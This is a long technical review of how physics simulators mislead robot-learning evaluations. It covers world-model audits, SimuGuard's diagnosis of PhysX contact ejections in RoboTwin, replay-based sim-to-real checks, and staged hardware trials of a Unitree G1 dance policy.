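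To test whether recorded falls would fix the simulator, the auditor generated six million further steps in the physics model, partly with random motion and partly with earlier policies, many of which fell often. Simulators trained on these data made the opposite mistake and predicted too many falls. In one, the developers' policy fell in 15.5% of predicted episodes, although it almost never fell in the physics model. Policies trained in the new simulators didn't walk either. The auditor later found mistakes in how these simulators were trained, so the experiment doesn't settle how much recorded falls would help.

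The audit also suggests that replay error is an unreliable way to judge a corrected simulator. The auditor made 18 copies of the developers' simulator and trained each a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted the next step and the next eight steps more accurately, but 13 produced policies that mostly failed to walk. Gao and colleagues saw a milder version of this with ASAP. Training the correction on 1.5-second replays gave the lowest replay error, but one-second replays gave the best policies.

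Running a trusted policy inside each simulator predicted the results better. Policies trained in a simulator were more likely to walk if a policy that walks well in the physics model also walked well in that simulator. The auditor warns that this check may measure only how much each simulator differs from the developers' version. A team building its first simulator may also have no trusted policy to run.

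### What RWM-U did on real robots

Li, Krause and Hutter had already tested their method, RWM-U, on hardware in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025). They trained policies from recorded data alone and ran them on a real ANYmal D and Unitree G1. The robots walked, so the failures in the audit don't mean that the method can't work.

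RWM-U contains five networks that each predict the next state. Where they disagree, the simulator is probably unreliable, so training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r̃ = r − λu,

where u is the disagreement and λ sets the size of the penalty. With too small a λ, the policy exploits the simulator's errors. With too large a λ, it becomes so cautious that the robot stands still or barely moves. The audit found that this disagreement ranks errors well but greatly understates them. After 100 predicted steps, only 4.6% of true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, when about 68% should have.

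To collect real data, Li and colleagues let the robot walk for about an hour while software gave it random speeds and directions. The software rejected any command that would have taken the robot outside a safe rectangle. This produced about 200,000 time steps of data, with no falls or collisions.

Policies trained on these real recordings alone performed reasonably well. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to the absence of failures, because the simulator had to predict only ordinary walking and the penalty discouraged the policy from trying anything else. The penalty was not enough when the auditor rebuilt the simulator with five networks. One policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

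Training on real recordings alone was also not fully stable. The recordings lacked labels for when the legs touched something, which the simulator needs to calculate rewards accurately, so training was noisy. Adding simulated data with these labels made the policies more stable. Li and colleagues report that policies trained with both kinds of data outperformed policies trained only in a physics simulator.

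Combining real walking with simulated falls is a reasonable compromise, because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking. But the simulated falls still include any errors in how the simulator models impacts, and a recording of a robot that never fell can't correct them.

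## Replaying manipulation failures to separate policy errors from physics engine errors

Simulator exploits inflate a policy's score, but a simulator can also make a good policy look bad. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, describe a simulated robot that placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

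The task comes from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. A video of the episode shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the launch happens between two frames. Zhou and colleagues therefore built SimuGuard, which records enough detail to tell whether the policy or the physics engine (the software that calculates motion and contact) caused a failure. They mainly tested LingBot-VA and HyVLA, two policies that work from camera images and written instructions.

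### From a recording to a rerun

The diagnosis has four steps:

1. Record the motor commands, every object's position and velocity, and every contact at each physics step. In the researchers' checks, objects followed identical paths with the recorder on and off.
2. Flag any object that suddenly speeds up just after a contact, unless gravity or the robot explains it. The object's speed must exceed 1.5 times √(2gΔz), the speed of free fall from the height Δz that it has just dropped. After a 5 cm drop, for example, it must exceed about 1.5 m/s. SimuGuard also ignores objects that the robot moves indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot shoves.
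3. Replay the episode exactly, by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and applying the recorded commands from the first step. Starting partway through doesn't work. PhysX, RoboTwin's physics engine, can't fully restore a saved state once objects touch, and the paths drift apart by millimetres to centimetres.
4. Rerun the episode with the same commands and one setting changed, and score it with the benchmark's own success check.

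The most useful setting was the depenetration limit, the maximum speed at which the engine may push overlapping objects apart. Unlike real solid objects, simulated ones can end up slightly inside each other, and the engine then has to separate them.

### Why changing one setting supports a causal claim

An exact replay always ends the same way. Zhou and colleagues introduced each change 0.1 seconds before the object shot away and checked that the replay matched the recording bit for bit until then. Any later difference must therefore come from the change. Nobody can run this comparison on a real robot, because the robot can't be returned to exactly the same state.

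The replay must also keep the commands fixed, because the policy's choices are partly random and a success with new commands is weak evidence about the physics. When the researchers let LingBot-VA choose new commands from one second before the ejection, with the physics unchanged, 10 of 21 failed episodes with a can succeeded.

The timing of the depenetration limit matters for a similar reason. Two of LingBot-VA's failures with the can involved no ejection, yet a limit of 1 m/s applied from the first step turned both into successes, probably because it altered earlier contacts.

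Switching on the same limit just before the ejection turned 18 of the 21 failures into successes. Making the can ten times heavier did so for 14, and having the engine refine its contact calculation more times per step did so for 12. Because such different changes each fixed more than half of the failures, a success alone is weak evidence for any one explanation. The can's peak speed after the change separates the explanations better. Its median was 1.4 m/s with the limit, 3.7 m/s with the heavier can and 11.2 m/s with the more refined calculation.

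The limit might also turn failures unrelated to ejections into successes. To check, Zhou and colleagues applied a shorter version, which affects one object for 0.3 seconds, to 133 episodes without ejections. No outcome changed, but only ten of those episodes were failures, so the limit could still reverse up to about a quarter of such failures (a 95% bound).

### A contact between objects that were not touching

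These reruns showed that the engine threw the can by separating it from the basket too fast, but not why it registered an overlap when the two usually weren't overlapping. When the ejections began, PhysX registered a median overlap of 21.5 mm, even though the can had moved less than 1 mm in that step. In the episodes that the researchers traced, the pieces of can and basket involved were typically 15 mm apart. Removing a 21.5 mm overlap in a single 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5.4 m/s.

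The fault was a fixed threshold. To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX builds triangles from their corner points and discards a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin to use if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

where ab and ac are two of its sides, in metres. The right side is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. A right triangle with two 1.8 cm sides gives (0.018²)², or about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so PhysX discards it although it isn't thin at all. The pieces that make up a basket's wall are small enough to trigger this. The search then stops early, and PhysX can mistake a gap for a deep overlap.

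A later version of PhysX uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶ instead. Zhou and colleagues fed recorded positions into the contact code outside the simulator. With the old threshold, the code returned all 20 false contacts they had traced, and with the new one it returned none of them, while four real contacts kept their depth. This test also changes one parameter, and it is stronger evidence than the rescues because the change removes the false contacts without altering the real ones.

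The researchers then changed only this threshold in a copy of RoboTwin's engine and ran RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object. On 60 versions of the can task, the number of demonstrations with an ejection fell from 18 to 1. Since the script had been failing in the same way as the policies, the ejections came from an ordinary modelling error rather than from either policy. The error made the test too hard, just as sliding made Habitat's too easy.

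The depenetration limit would be a poor permanent fix. In the game engine Unity, very large values of a similar setting can cause instability and very small ones may fail to separate objects, according to the manual page *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*. When Zhou and colleagues kept the limit on for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's successes at putting various objects into a basket fell from 18 to 10 out of 20.

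### How often the simulator was at fault

LingBot-VA ran 2,060 episodes across RoboTwin's 50 tasks, and 80 of them contained an ejection. Most of those 80 episodes were in five tasks involving baskets or stacked bowls. In these five tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an ejection, compared with 12 of its 146 failures in the other 45 tasks. HyVLA had ejections in 6 of its 10 failures in the same five tasks and in none of its 38 failures in six others.

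Ejections can also help a policy, since a can may land back in the basket. When the researchers replayed LingBot-VA's affected episodes from the five tasks with the short limit, 21 of 40 failures became successes, but 10 of 19 successes became failures. Its success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. Dropping the affected episodes would have given 98.0%, but that assumes they were no harder than the rest.

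New runs in the repaired engine make a correction unnecessary. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 runs there, compared with 89 of 100 in the released engine. On 39 other tasks, its results hardly changed, with 719 successes out of 780 in the repaired engine and 721 in the released one.

Ejections were rarer and slower in LIBERO and RoboCasa, two benchmarks that use the engine MuJoCo, which removes overlaps over several steps. One policy was checked on each, with ejections in 2 of 400 episodes on LIBERO and 5 of 300 on RoboCasa. On RoboLab, a benchmark that uses PhysX, SimuGuard flagged 764 of 4,800 episodes from two policies, but a person who checked a sample of the flags judged only 26% to be real. Adjusting for this raised the policies' success rates by less than half a percentage point. SimuGuard is therefore better at choosing episodes for people to check than at correcting scores by itself.

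### Ranking five models against a real robot

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the repair helped RoboTwin predict results on a real two-armed robot. They fine-tuned five models on 100 real demonstrations of each of three tasks, then ran each model ten times per task, for a total of 150 real trials.

| Model | Successes on the robot (of 30) | Successes in the released engine (of 100) | Successes in the repaired engine (of 100) |
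|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 89 | 98 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 86 | 98 |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 82 | 95 |
| HyVLA | 20 | 90 | 94 |
| StarVLA | 10 | 60 | 71 |

The released engine ranked HyVLA first, but HyVLA came fourth on the robot. The repaired engine matched the robot's order, apart from a tie for first place. The repair raised Spearman's correlation between the simulated and real results from 0.40 to 0.97. Unlike the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient used for Habitat, Spearman's correlation compares only the order.

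This is encouraging but fragile. On the robot, only four successes separated the top four models, so another 30 trials each could easily reorder them. HyVLA's rank in the repaired engine is also uncertain. It succeeded in 196 of 200 further runs, bringing its total to 290 out of 300, or 96.7%. That would move it up to third and lower the correlation to about 0.87.

A second comparison found no benefit from correcting for ejections. It covered eight models on RoboDojo, a PhysX benchmark with published results from real robots. Removing the ejections did not change the models' ranking, and the correlation with real success rates stayed at 0.81. Ejections probably distort rankings only when they are common and affect some models more than others.

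### Why real recordings are harder to replay

The outcome of replaying recorded commands is very sensitive to the engine's physics. Zhou and colleagues replayed LingBot-VA's commands from the five tasks in the repaired engine, with identical starting positions. The repair changed only one number, a threshold that also slightly affects how the gripper touches objects. Of 197 originally successful runs without an ejection, 27 failed when replayed.

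A recording from a real robot adds another difficulty, because nobody knows exactly where the objects started. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used 3,525 recordings of a person steering a two-armed humanoid through seven tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and covering a ball with a cup. To make simulated versions for training policies, they estimated the objects' positions from the first camera image of each recording and replayed the robot's commands in simulation. A small error in position can make the fingers touch an object at the wrong moment, so a grasp that worked in reality fails in simulation.

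If a replay fails, the software shifts the objects by up to 1 cm along each horizontal axis, turns them by a random angle, and runs the same commands again. It stops at the first success or after eight attempts. Of the recordings, 3,445, or about 98%, had a successful replay.

### Can retrying hide the mismatch?

Retrying a replay from different starting positions can hide a physics engine error. For example, if the simulated fingers have too little friction, a block can slip from a grip that held it in reality. The grip may hold if the block starts 5 mm further into the hand. The retry procedure will eventually find such a position and record a success, so the friction error doesn't show up in the results. Delta actions can similarly hide errors from elsewhere in the simulator by changing the commands instead of the starting position.

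Wang and colleagues report only the success rate after eight attempts, which is weak evidence of how often the first attempt worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the final rate would be 1 − (1 − p)⁸, so a p of 0.38 would give a final rate of about 98%.

They also adjusted the starting positions by hand for each task before replaying the recordings, partly to compensate for errors in the simulator's dynamics. This is reasonable for producing training data, since a policy can learn from a successful grasp that started a few millimetres from the original position. It is a problem only if someone reads the 98% as a measure of the simulator's accuracy.

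A team that wanted to measure accuracy could keep the retries but also record the success rate on the first attempt, which would be the most informative figure, and the size and direction of the successful shifts. Camera errors should scatter in all directions, so shifts that mostly push the object deeper into the hand would suggest that the simulated grip is too weak. The range of shifts should match the camera's measured error. Allowing any angle makes no difference for a ball, but turning a fallen cup to point the other way changes the task. Finally, the team could replay recordings of real failures. If many of them succeed within eight attempts, the procedure is too lenient.

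As separate evidence about their simulator, Wang and colleagues trained six models on the real recordings and again on the simulated ones. They then tested each version in the setting its recordings came from, with 20 real and 200 simulated trials per task. The success rates differed by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the models' overall ranking was the same. But these are not paired trials, because the policies trained on simulated recordings could have adapted to the simulator's errors.

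The agreement is also closer than expected by chance. For the three best models, random variation alone would separate the real and simulated rates by nearly 9 points on average, even if the true rates were identical. The reported gap is 2.5 points. Spreading the starting positions evenly instead of drawing them at random could reduce the variation, but Wang and colleagues describe the positions as random and don't discuss the discrepancy.

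### Comparing commands, objects and scores separately

A replay can go wrong in several places, and a single success or failure result doesn't show where. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures command response, object motion and task score separately. If the simulated joints don't follow the real ones, the fault lies in the motor model or the path that commands take to it. If the joints match but the object moves differently, the likely causes are errors in the simulated friction, shape, mass or starting position.

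If both match but the score still differs, the fault is probably in the scoring. For example, RoboTwin's success check reads the last commanded gripper opening, a value that doesn't affect the motion. When Zhou and colleagues left this value out of their replays of 12 failed attempts to stack bowls, only seven received their original result.

Across 22 combinations of robot and task, Genie Sim's simulated task scores had a correlation of 0.97 with real ones. Most of these tests ran the same policy, trained on real data, in both places, so it had no chance to adapt to the simulator. Because each point in the correlation is a different task or robot, the result shows that hard real-world tasks are also hard in the simulator. It does not show that the simulator can rank several policies on one task.

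Yang and colleagues replayed recordings of a real robot handling five objects, with one recording per object. They kept the robot's settings fixed, left the simulated object free to move, and varied only the object's properties or the physics engine.

The sponge results show that contact properties fitted in one physics engine may not work in another. The researchers tried 120 sets of contact properties in MuJoCo and reduced the average error in the sponge's position from 35 to 21 mm. When they moved the fitted properties to PhysX, the error in that engine rose from 26 to 525 mm, and the robot failed to lift the sponge. They suspect that PhysX has no exact equivalent of MuJoCo's soft contact settings. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which the choice of contact engine also strongly affected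 how accurately a simulator reproduced manipulation.

A different problem appeared when the robot passed a shuttlecock from one hand to the other. In PhysX, the shuttlecock rolled away before the robot could grasp it, until the researchers added strong damping to its rotation. The robot then completed the task with both the original and the fitted properties, so the score was the same and could not be used to tell which properties were better. The fitted ones made the shuttlecock's path slightly less accurate.

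An accurate simulated path can leave an important property, such as an object's mass, unknown. Yang and colleagues varied the mass of a simulated kettle from 0.4 to 1.6 kg, and the error in its position stayed between 29.1 and 29.5 mm. The robot held the kettle firmly and moved it slowly, so its weight hardly affected where it went. Estimating the mass would require torque measurements or a recording of a faster movement.

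## Eleven versions of a dance policy tested in stages on a humanoid

Zhou and colleagues diagnosed simulated failures by changing one setting at a time. With a real humanoid, an engineer can instead change one thing between versions of a policy and run each version on the robot. Hesham Shehata, of the Tokyo company Arithmer, set out to do this in *From Festival Video to the Stage*. The paper covers eleven versions of a policy that makes a Unitree G1 perform Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance. The first version fell after about ten seconds, and the tenth danced for 9.7 minutes without a rope.

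Each version went through a series of increasingly exposed tests and had to meet a condition at each stage before going on to the next. The trials led Shehata to two causes of failure. The policy relied on a position estimate that is accurate in simulation but drifts on a real robot, and the files that carried policies to the robot contained wrong motor settings. The wrong settings caused what looked like a reality gap, but they had nothing to do with the simulator's physics.

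### A 43-second dance, trained ten seconds at a time

Awa Odori is hard for a humanoid. The dancer's arms stay overhead, which raises the centre of mass, and the dancer balances on one leg in parts of the routine. It lasts 43 seconds, so small errors have time to build up into a fall.

Shehata reconstructed the movements from an ordinary video of a professional dancer, fitted them to the G1's 29 joints, and trained a policy to follow them. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong et al., 2025) introduced the training method. Each policy learns one motion, so any change to the dance requires more training, which took about two hours on a single consumer graphics card.

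A training episode lasts ten seconds and starts at a random point in the dance. It counts as a success if the simulated robot reaches the end without straying too far from the reference motion. A success rate p over ten seconds is therefore not the success rate for the whole dance. If failures were equally likely at every moment, the chance of getting through T seconds would be

p^(T/10).

The first version succeeded in 98.3% of simulated episodes, which corresponds to a success rate of about 93% over the full 43-second dance. The tenth succeeded in 99.7% of episodes, or about 84% over its full 9.7 minutes. The full-dance estimates are rough and probably too low, because the simulator also pushed the robot at intervals and started more episodes in the difficult parts. Still, the length of the dance can't explain why the first version fell in every recorded trial on the real robot.

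### The stages and their conditions

A new version moved through three stages:

1. Shehata replayed the exported policy in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used for training. The replay ran through the same runtime code as the real robot, so it tested some of the deployment software along with the policy.
2. The policy made its first run on the robot under the protection of a crane. The software took three seconds to move the joints from their measured position to a standard pose, then took another five to blend in the policy's commands.
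3. The robot danced on the open floor only after a clean run under the crane.

Two further rules applied to every hardware trial. The battery had to hold at least 30 to 40% of its charge, which makes it less likely that a weak battery causes a failure that looks like a bad policy. The software also recorded joint positions, speeds, estimated torques and orientation readings 100 times a second, so even a fall that takes half a second leaves about 50 rows of data. (The crane stage has dangers of its own, since a policy that never trained with a rope can react violently to one.)

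Other teams working with the G1 use similar gates. In *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026), researchers ran an action on the robot only if it had passed in a second simulator, partly to protect the person supervising on site.

*Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026) sets numerical limits for its simulated stage, which leave less room for judgement than requiring a "clean" run. The researchers reject a motion if the robot's pelvis drops below 0.25 m, tilts more than 60 degrees, or stays more than 0.30 m below the reference for over half a second. Comparing the pelvis with the reference keeps an intended squat from counting as a fall. They mark a motion for caution if it starts more than 0.6 radians from the standing pose or turns any joint faster than 8 radians per second.

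### Taking over from the factory controller

For a performance, the G1 has to walk on stage under the manufacturer's controller and then switch to the learned policies. Its firmware releases control of the motors only when the robot is in damping, a state in which the motors resist movement but don't hold a pose, so nothing keeps the robot standing for a moment during the switch. In three measured runs of the final design, this gap lasted 45 to 141 milliseconds, and the knee sagged by 3 to 5 degrees.

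The software returned the robot to damping if its body tilted by more than 0.35 radians, or 20 degrees. This limit stopped an earlier design, which moved the joints gradually from the pose in which the software had caught the robot to the policy's standard pose. Turning the ankles of a standing robot rotates its whole body, and the G1 reached the limit after 1.9 seconds.

Another design held the robot still using the walking controller's ankle stiffness, and the robot slowly collapsed. A rough calculation shows why. A standing robot behaves like a pendulum balanced upside down on its ankles. If it leans by a small angle θ, gravity tips it further with a torque of mghθ, and two ankles of stiffness k push back with 2kθ. The robot stays up only if

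2k > mgh.

The G1 weighs about 35 kg. If its centre of mass is 0.7 m above the ankles, gravity's toppling torque grows by about 240 Nm per radian of lean, so each ankle needs a stiffness of at least 120 Nm per radian. The walking controller uses 80, which is enough while it keeps adjusting the ankles' target angles but too little to hold a fixed pose. Shehata's final design uses at least 150, holds the pose, and fades in a balance policy over three seconds.

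Both failures were faults in the deployment software, and retraining the dance policy would not have fixed them.

### What changed between versions

The table shows seven of the eleven versions. The reward and success rate are averages over the last 500 rounds of training.

| Version | Main change | Simulated reward | Simulated success | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original motion | 38.6 | 98.3% | At least three trials, all falls |
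| 2 | Corrected domain randomization | 40.0 | 98.5% | Two completions on foam, steadied by hand |
| 3 | Constant errors added to position, orientation and velocity readings | 34.9 | 97.6% | 22 seconds on a hard floor without a rope |
| 4 | Smaller leg movements | 41.7 | 99.6% | Completed, but visibly unstable |
| 5 | Smaller leg movements, dancing in place | 43.8 | 99.7% | Three of three routines on a hard floor, with a fall at the abrupt ending |
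| 6 | A final section that brings the robot to a standstill | 44.1 | 99.7% | Complete 46-second routine on a hard floor |
| 10 | Continuous 9.7-minute dance | 44.6 | 99.7% | Complete performance without a rope |

The success rate in simulation did little to distinguish these policies. It stayed between 97.6% and 99.7%, while results on the robot ranged from immediate falls to a complete long performance. Version 4, which wobbled, had nearly the same simulated success rate as version 5.

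Version 3 had a lower reward than version 2 but did better on the robot. Version 3's reward was measured with artificial errors in its sensor readings, which would lower almost any policy's score, so this is not quite the kind of ranking error that Kadian and colleagues found in Habitat. To compare the two policies fairly, Shehata would have had to run both in both versions of the simulator.

Versions 4 and 5 made the dance itself easier. Shehata scaled down the leg movements, using factors of 0.5 and 0.3, and left the arms alone because they give Awa Odori its character. This is an easy and sensible fix for a performance. But because the robot was attempting a gentler routine, version 5's three completions aren't evidence of a more accurate simulator or a more robust policy. No version completed the original leg movements on a hard floor without help.

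The last fall in version 5's routine had a different cause. At the end of the dance, the software switches from the dance policy, which uses a leg stiffness of at most 99 Nm per radian, to a walking policy that uses up to 300. Because the video ended abruptly, the robot was still moving when this switch happened. Version 6 returns the robot to its opening stance first, and the switch then works.

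### A position estimate that drifts

One of the policy's inputs is the difference between the robot's position and its target position in the reference motion. The simulator provides the robot's exact position, and training adds a little random noise to it. On a real G1, the state estimator uses joint and orientation sensors, none of which measures the robot's position directly, so errors in its position estimate accumulate.

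The reading along one axis can be written as

zₜ = (p*ₜ − pₜ) + b + nₜ,

where p*ₜ is the position in the reference motion, pₜ is the robot's true position, nₜ is fresh noise with an average of zero, and b is an error that persists. Ordinary training sets b to zero. The noise then averages out over many steps, and a policy can safely move the robot until the reading is close to zero. If b is 0.3 m on the real robot, the same behaviour carries the robot 0.3 m away from where it should be. If b keeps growing, the robot keeps stepping after it, even in parts of the dance that balance on one leg.

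For version 3, Shehata gave each ten-second episode its own constant errors, up to 0.15 m in the position reading and up to 0.10 in the orientation and velocity readings. The reward still depended on the true position, so the policy could no longer increase its reward by following the position reading closely. Its average position error in simulation rose from 0.13 m to 0.53 m.

That rise fits the intended explanation. If a policy fully followed the faulty reading, the reading would add at most 0.26 m to its ordinary error of about 0.13 m, even with the maximum error on all three axes. Version 3 strayed further than that, so it had probably learned to give the reading less weight. However, its orientation error also tripled, so part of the rise may reflect less precise control.

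This was an ordinary modelling error in a simulated sensor. It resembles an exploit because training favoured a behaviour that works only when the position estimate is unrealistically good. But the engineer wanted the robot to return to the right spot, whereas the Open Ant's jittering feet were unwanted. Replaying version 2 in a simulator with a drifting position estimate would have shown how heavily the policy depended on it. An ordinary MuJoCo replay can't reveal the problem if MuJoCo also supplies an accurate position.

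Liao and colleagues offer a simpler remedy. They leave out the position and linear velocity inputs when the state estimator is unreliable. Without these inputs, the policy can't react to a false position estimate, but it also can't bring the robot back to its intended position. For motions such as getting up from the ground, where the estimator's assumptions about contact fail, they either removed the inputs or corrected the position with a laser scanner. They still report occasional failures caused by drift.

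Only version 3 trained with the constant errors. Shehata had removed them to export the policy and did not restore them for later versions. The position error of those versions in simulation fell back to between 0.10 and 0.13 m, and they were apparently following the position estimate again. In October 2026, version 10 finished its 9.7-minute dance about 1.5 m behind its starting point.

The robot had briefly lost its balance several times, and each recovery left it a few centimetres further back. If each recovery moved it back 3 cm, it would have needed 50 of them, or one every 12 seconds, to cover the whole distance. Shehata describes the stumbles as occasional, so drift in the estimate probably contributed too. The same policy had drifted less three months earlier, and the suspected cause is a change in the calibration of the joints or orientation sensor.

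Shehata proposes retraining the long-dance policy with constant errors. This might stop the policy from following a drifting estimate but would weaken its ability to return after a stumble. A ten-minute performance may need an outside position measurement, or a walking policy that moves the robot back to its mark between parts of the dance.

### Motor settings corrupted on export

Each exported file contains the neural network and eleven entries that the robot's software reads as settings, including the stiffness and damping of every joint. The software applies them to the motors whenever it switches to the dance policy.

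With a stiffness of 99 Nm per radian, a target 10 degrees from the joint's current angle calls for about 17 Nm. If the file gives a stiffness 20% too high, the same command calls for about 21 Nm. The network cannot directly detect that the setting is wrong.

Shehata traces the corruption to domain randomization: the export tool could save randomized values from training instead of the intended ones. From version 2 on, training varied joint stiffness and damping by up to 20% in either direction. The exact conditions that trigger the fault are unpublished, so the size of the errors in the bad files is unknown.

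Because the policy performed very well in simulation, the robot's trembling and falls looked like a reality gap. But when Shehata exported the policy again, the robot was unstable in a different way. An error in the simulator's physics would have affected the network during training, and exporting the same network again would not change that effect.

This suggests a simple test, which needs no robot, to run before blaming the simulator. An engineer can export a policy twice and compare the settings in the two files with each other and with the intended values. Shehata built an automatic check that detects corrupted files and files with no settings, a repair that keeps the trained network, and a change to the export code that prevents the fault.

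It is less clear why the simulated replay didn't expose the fault. Perhaps a policy trained with stiffness varied by 20% can tolerate such errors in a simulator, where little else is wrong, but not on the robot, where they add to friction, delays and a drifting position estimate.

The firmware of Asimov, another legged robot, also reads joint stiffness, damping and the standing pose from the policy file, so loading a different file changes them automatically. This makes a correct policy easy to move from one machine to another, but it also means that errors in the exported file directly affect how the joints respond.

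Some teams guard against mismatches before the robot moves. *Learning Expressive Humanoid Locomotion from Monocular Runway Videos for Robot Fashion Shows* (2026) reports using the same torque limits, stiffness, damping and command scaling in training and deployment, then testing the exported policy in MuJoCo with the deployment controller. The RAI Institute's *Exporter Tutorial* describes a tool that exports the processing of sensor readings and commands along with the network, then checks the result against the original training environment. That comparison should catch many export faults. It could miss one like Shehata's if the training environment held randomized values during export, because the file and the environment would contain the same wrong number.

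### How well the trials support the diagnoses

The main weakness of the dance study is that it records so few hardware trials. Most versions have one or two, some with a note that there may have been more, and even version 5's three passes in a row could come from a policy that fails fairly often. The results also don't show which falls happened under the crane and which on the open floor, so readers can't tell how many bad policies the crane stage caught.

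The trial table makes the results look better than the descriptions of the runs do. It defines a full completion as the whole routine performed without a rope and with the trained ending. It lists full completions for versions 2, 4 and 5, but the trained ending first appeared in version 6. Version 2's two completions were on foam with a person steadying the robot. The table lists no falls for version 5, although someone had to catch the robot at the end of the dance, and none for version 6, although the robot fell on foam.

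These problems matter most for the diagnosis of position drift. Versions 2 and 3 differed in more than the simulated sensor errors, although Shehata calls their comparison a controlled test in which only those errors changed. Version 2 ran on foam, which makes these policies fall, while version 3 ran on a hard floor. Version 3 also had 10,000 more rounds of training. Shehata reports using checked or repaired files from version 3 onwards, so version 2 may have run with corrupted motor settings. Any of these differences could have helped version 3.

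The paper acknowledges that floors, operators and sessions varied between versions, although it says elsewhere that all the trials used the same floor. Several versions also changed more than one thing. Versions 4 and 5 removed the constant sensor errors and altered the dance, and version 7 added the weight of the robot's new hands and changed the motion to give them more clearance.

The diagnosis of corrupted files is stronger because it doesn't depend on comparing falls. Without running the robot, an engineer can check whether a stored stiffness matches the intended value. But other engineers can't repeat the full diagnosis, because Shehata withholds the conditions that cause the corruption and describes the edits to the dance only in general terms.

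A better test of the drift diagnosis would alternate versions 2 and 3 on the same hard floor, with checked files and ten attempts each. The robot would dance for less than 15 minutes in total. Setting up each attempt and catching the robot would take much longer, but the whole test might still fit into a day.

### Why foam still caused falls

Every version consistently failed on foam unless someone helped the robot. The simulator had only rigid floors, so the policies never trained on foam. Shehata suggests varying the softness of the simulated ground, which remains untried for this dance.

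Softening the simulated contact may not be enough. In *Riding the Wave*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) put a different humanoid, the MagicBot Z1, on a trampoline. The robot fell after 9.1 seconds with a policy trained on rigid ground, and it also fell with one trained on contact of randomly varying softness. With a policy trained on a simulated elastic membrane, made of small masses joined by springs, it stayed up for a total of 657.5 seconds over three sessions while people pushed and kicked it.

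Two other policies had trained with simpler models of a moving surface, one a bouncing plate and the other a set of separate springs. Both kept the simulated robot standing on the membrane in 99.3% of tests with moderate pushes. On the real trampoline, the robot fell without being pushed, after 20.8 and 8.4 seconds respectively. Zhu and colleagues ran only one trained copy of each policy on the robot, so the exact times mean little, but the falls are striking given the nearly perfect simulated scores.

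A trampoline is an extreme case because it stores energy, throws the robot back up, and keeps moving between steps, while a foam mat mostly sinks. In simulation, the policies trained with varying contact softness stood in 94% of tests on the kind of soft ground they were trained on, and failed mainly on surfaces that moved. Shehata's proposal could therefore work for foam. Measuring how far the mat sinks and rebounds under a known weight would help decide which model to use.

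### Choosing motions by their simulated success

*DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with stricter simulation requirements and more hardware runs. The team at XPENG Robotics tested two versions of SONIC, a controller that can follow many different motions without retraining, on 25 short motions with a real G1. A controller could perform a motion on the robot only if it had succeeded in all its simulated runs and passed further checks on posture, tracking, motor behaviour and contacts. Each controller then performed each motion three times, for a total of 150 runs.

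These paired trials all used the same robot and starting procedure. With the standard controller, the average position error of the robot's body parts, measured relative to its root, was 3.08 cm in simulation and 3.41 cm on the robot. With a version designed to respond faster, the error was 3.28 cm in simulation and 3.89 cm on the robot. The standard controller did better on all seven of the study's measures, both in simulation and on the robot.

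The robot also moved more sharply than the simulator had predicted. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, can put stress on motors. Its 95th percentile was 17% higher on the robot than in simulation for the standard controller and 36% higher for the faster one. Average joint acceleration was lower on the robot, so averages alone would not have shown these peaks.

But Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 runs ended in a fall or an incomplete motion. Their results show how closely the robot tracked motions that had passed the gate, but not how often a perfect simulated record led to success on hardware. Shehata reports falls and completions, though from far fewer trials under less consistent conditions.

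The researchers didn't try the rejected motions on the robot, so they can't tell whether the gate excluded some that would have worked. Choosing motions with good simulated results may also favour those whose performance the simulator overestimates, another form of the optimizer's curse. Trying a few gentle rejected motions under a crane would be informative, at some risk to the robot.

Their main tracking measure would also miss the drift that affected the dancing robot. It subtracts the position of the robot's root before comparing body parts, so a robot could dance 1.5 m from where it should be and still have a small error. The simulated results suggest this matters. On the full benchmark of more than 1,000 motions, the standard controller avoided a hard failure in 90.8% of cases, but on average it completed only 72.7% of a motion before failing or drifting too far in position or heading.

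Drift did cause trouble in a separate test, where a robot had to approach and greet a person. The greeting worked from a band 0.40 m wide, and the robot's smallest corrective step was 0.20 m, which left 0.20 m of slack in simulation. On the real robot, the position estimate could be wrong by 0.10 to 0.20 m, so at most 0.10 m of slack remained. In one of eight real episodes, the greeting failed although both the navigation and greeting software had reported success. Adding the measured drift to the simulated stage could help engineers catch such a failure before the robot moves.

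## Humanoids that thrashed while hanging from test frames

A safety harness is a rope, crane or frame that catches or supports a legged robot during tests. It prevents damaging falls, but it can also put the robot in a situation its policy wasn't trained for. In two videos from 2025, humanoids hanging from test frames suddenly began to thrash. The first robot, in May, nearly hit two technicians. The second, in July, pulled its frame to the ground.

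Nobody has published recorded data or a technical report for either incident. The evidence consists of the videos and one operator's explanation, and journalists and viewers have added a lot of guesses.

### What the videos show

heise's *Malfunction* describes the May video. A Unitree H1 hangs from a frame and starts to flail its arms, and two engineers dodge the blows. The robot's movements had shifted the suspension device. One of the engineers managed to put it back in position and switch the robot off, and nobody was hurt.

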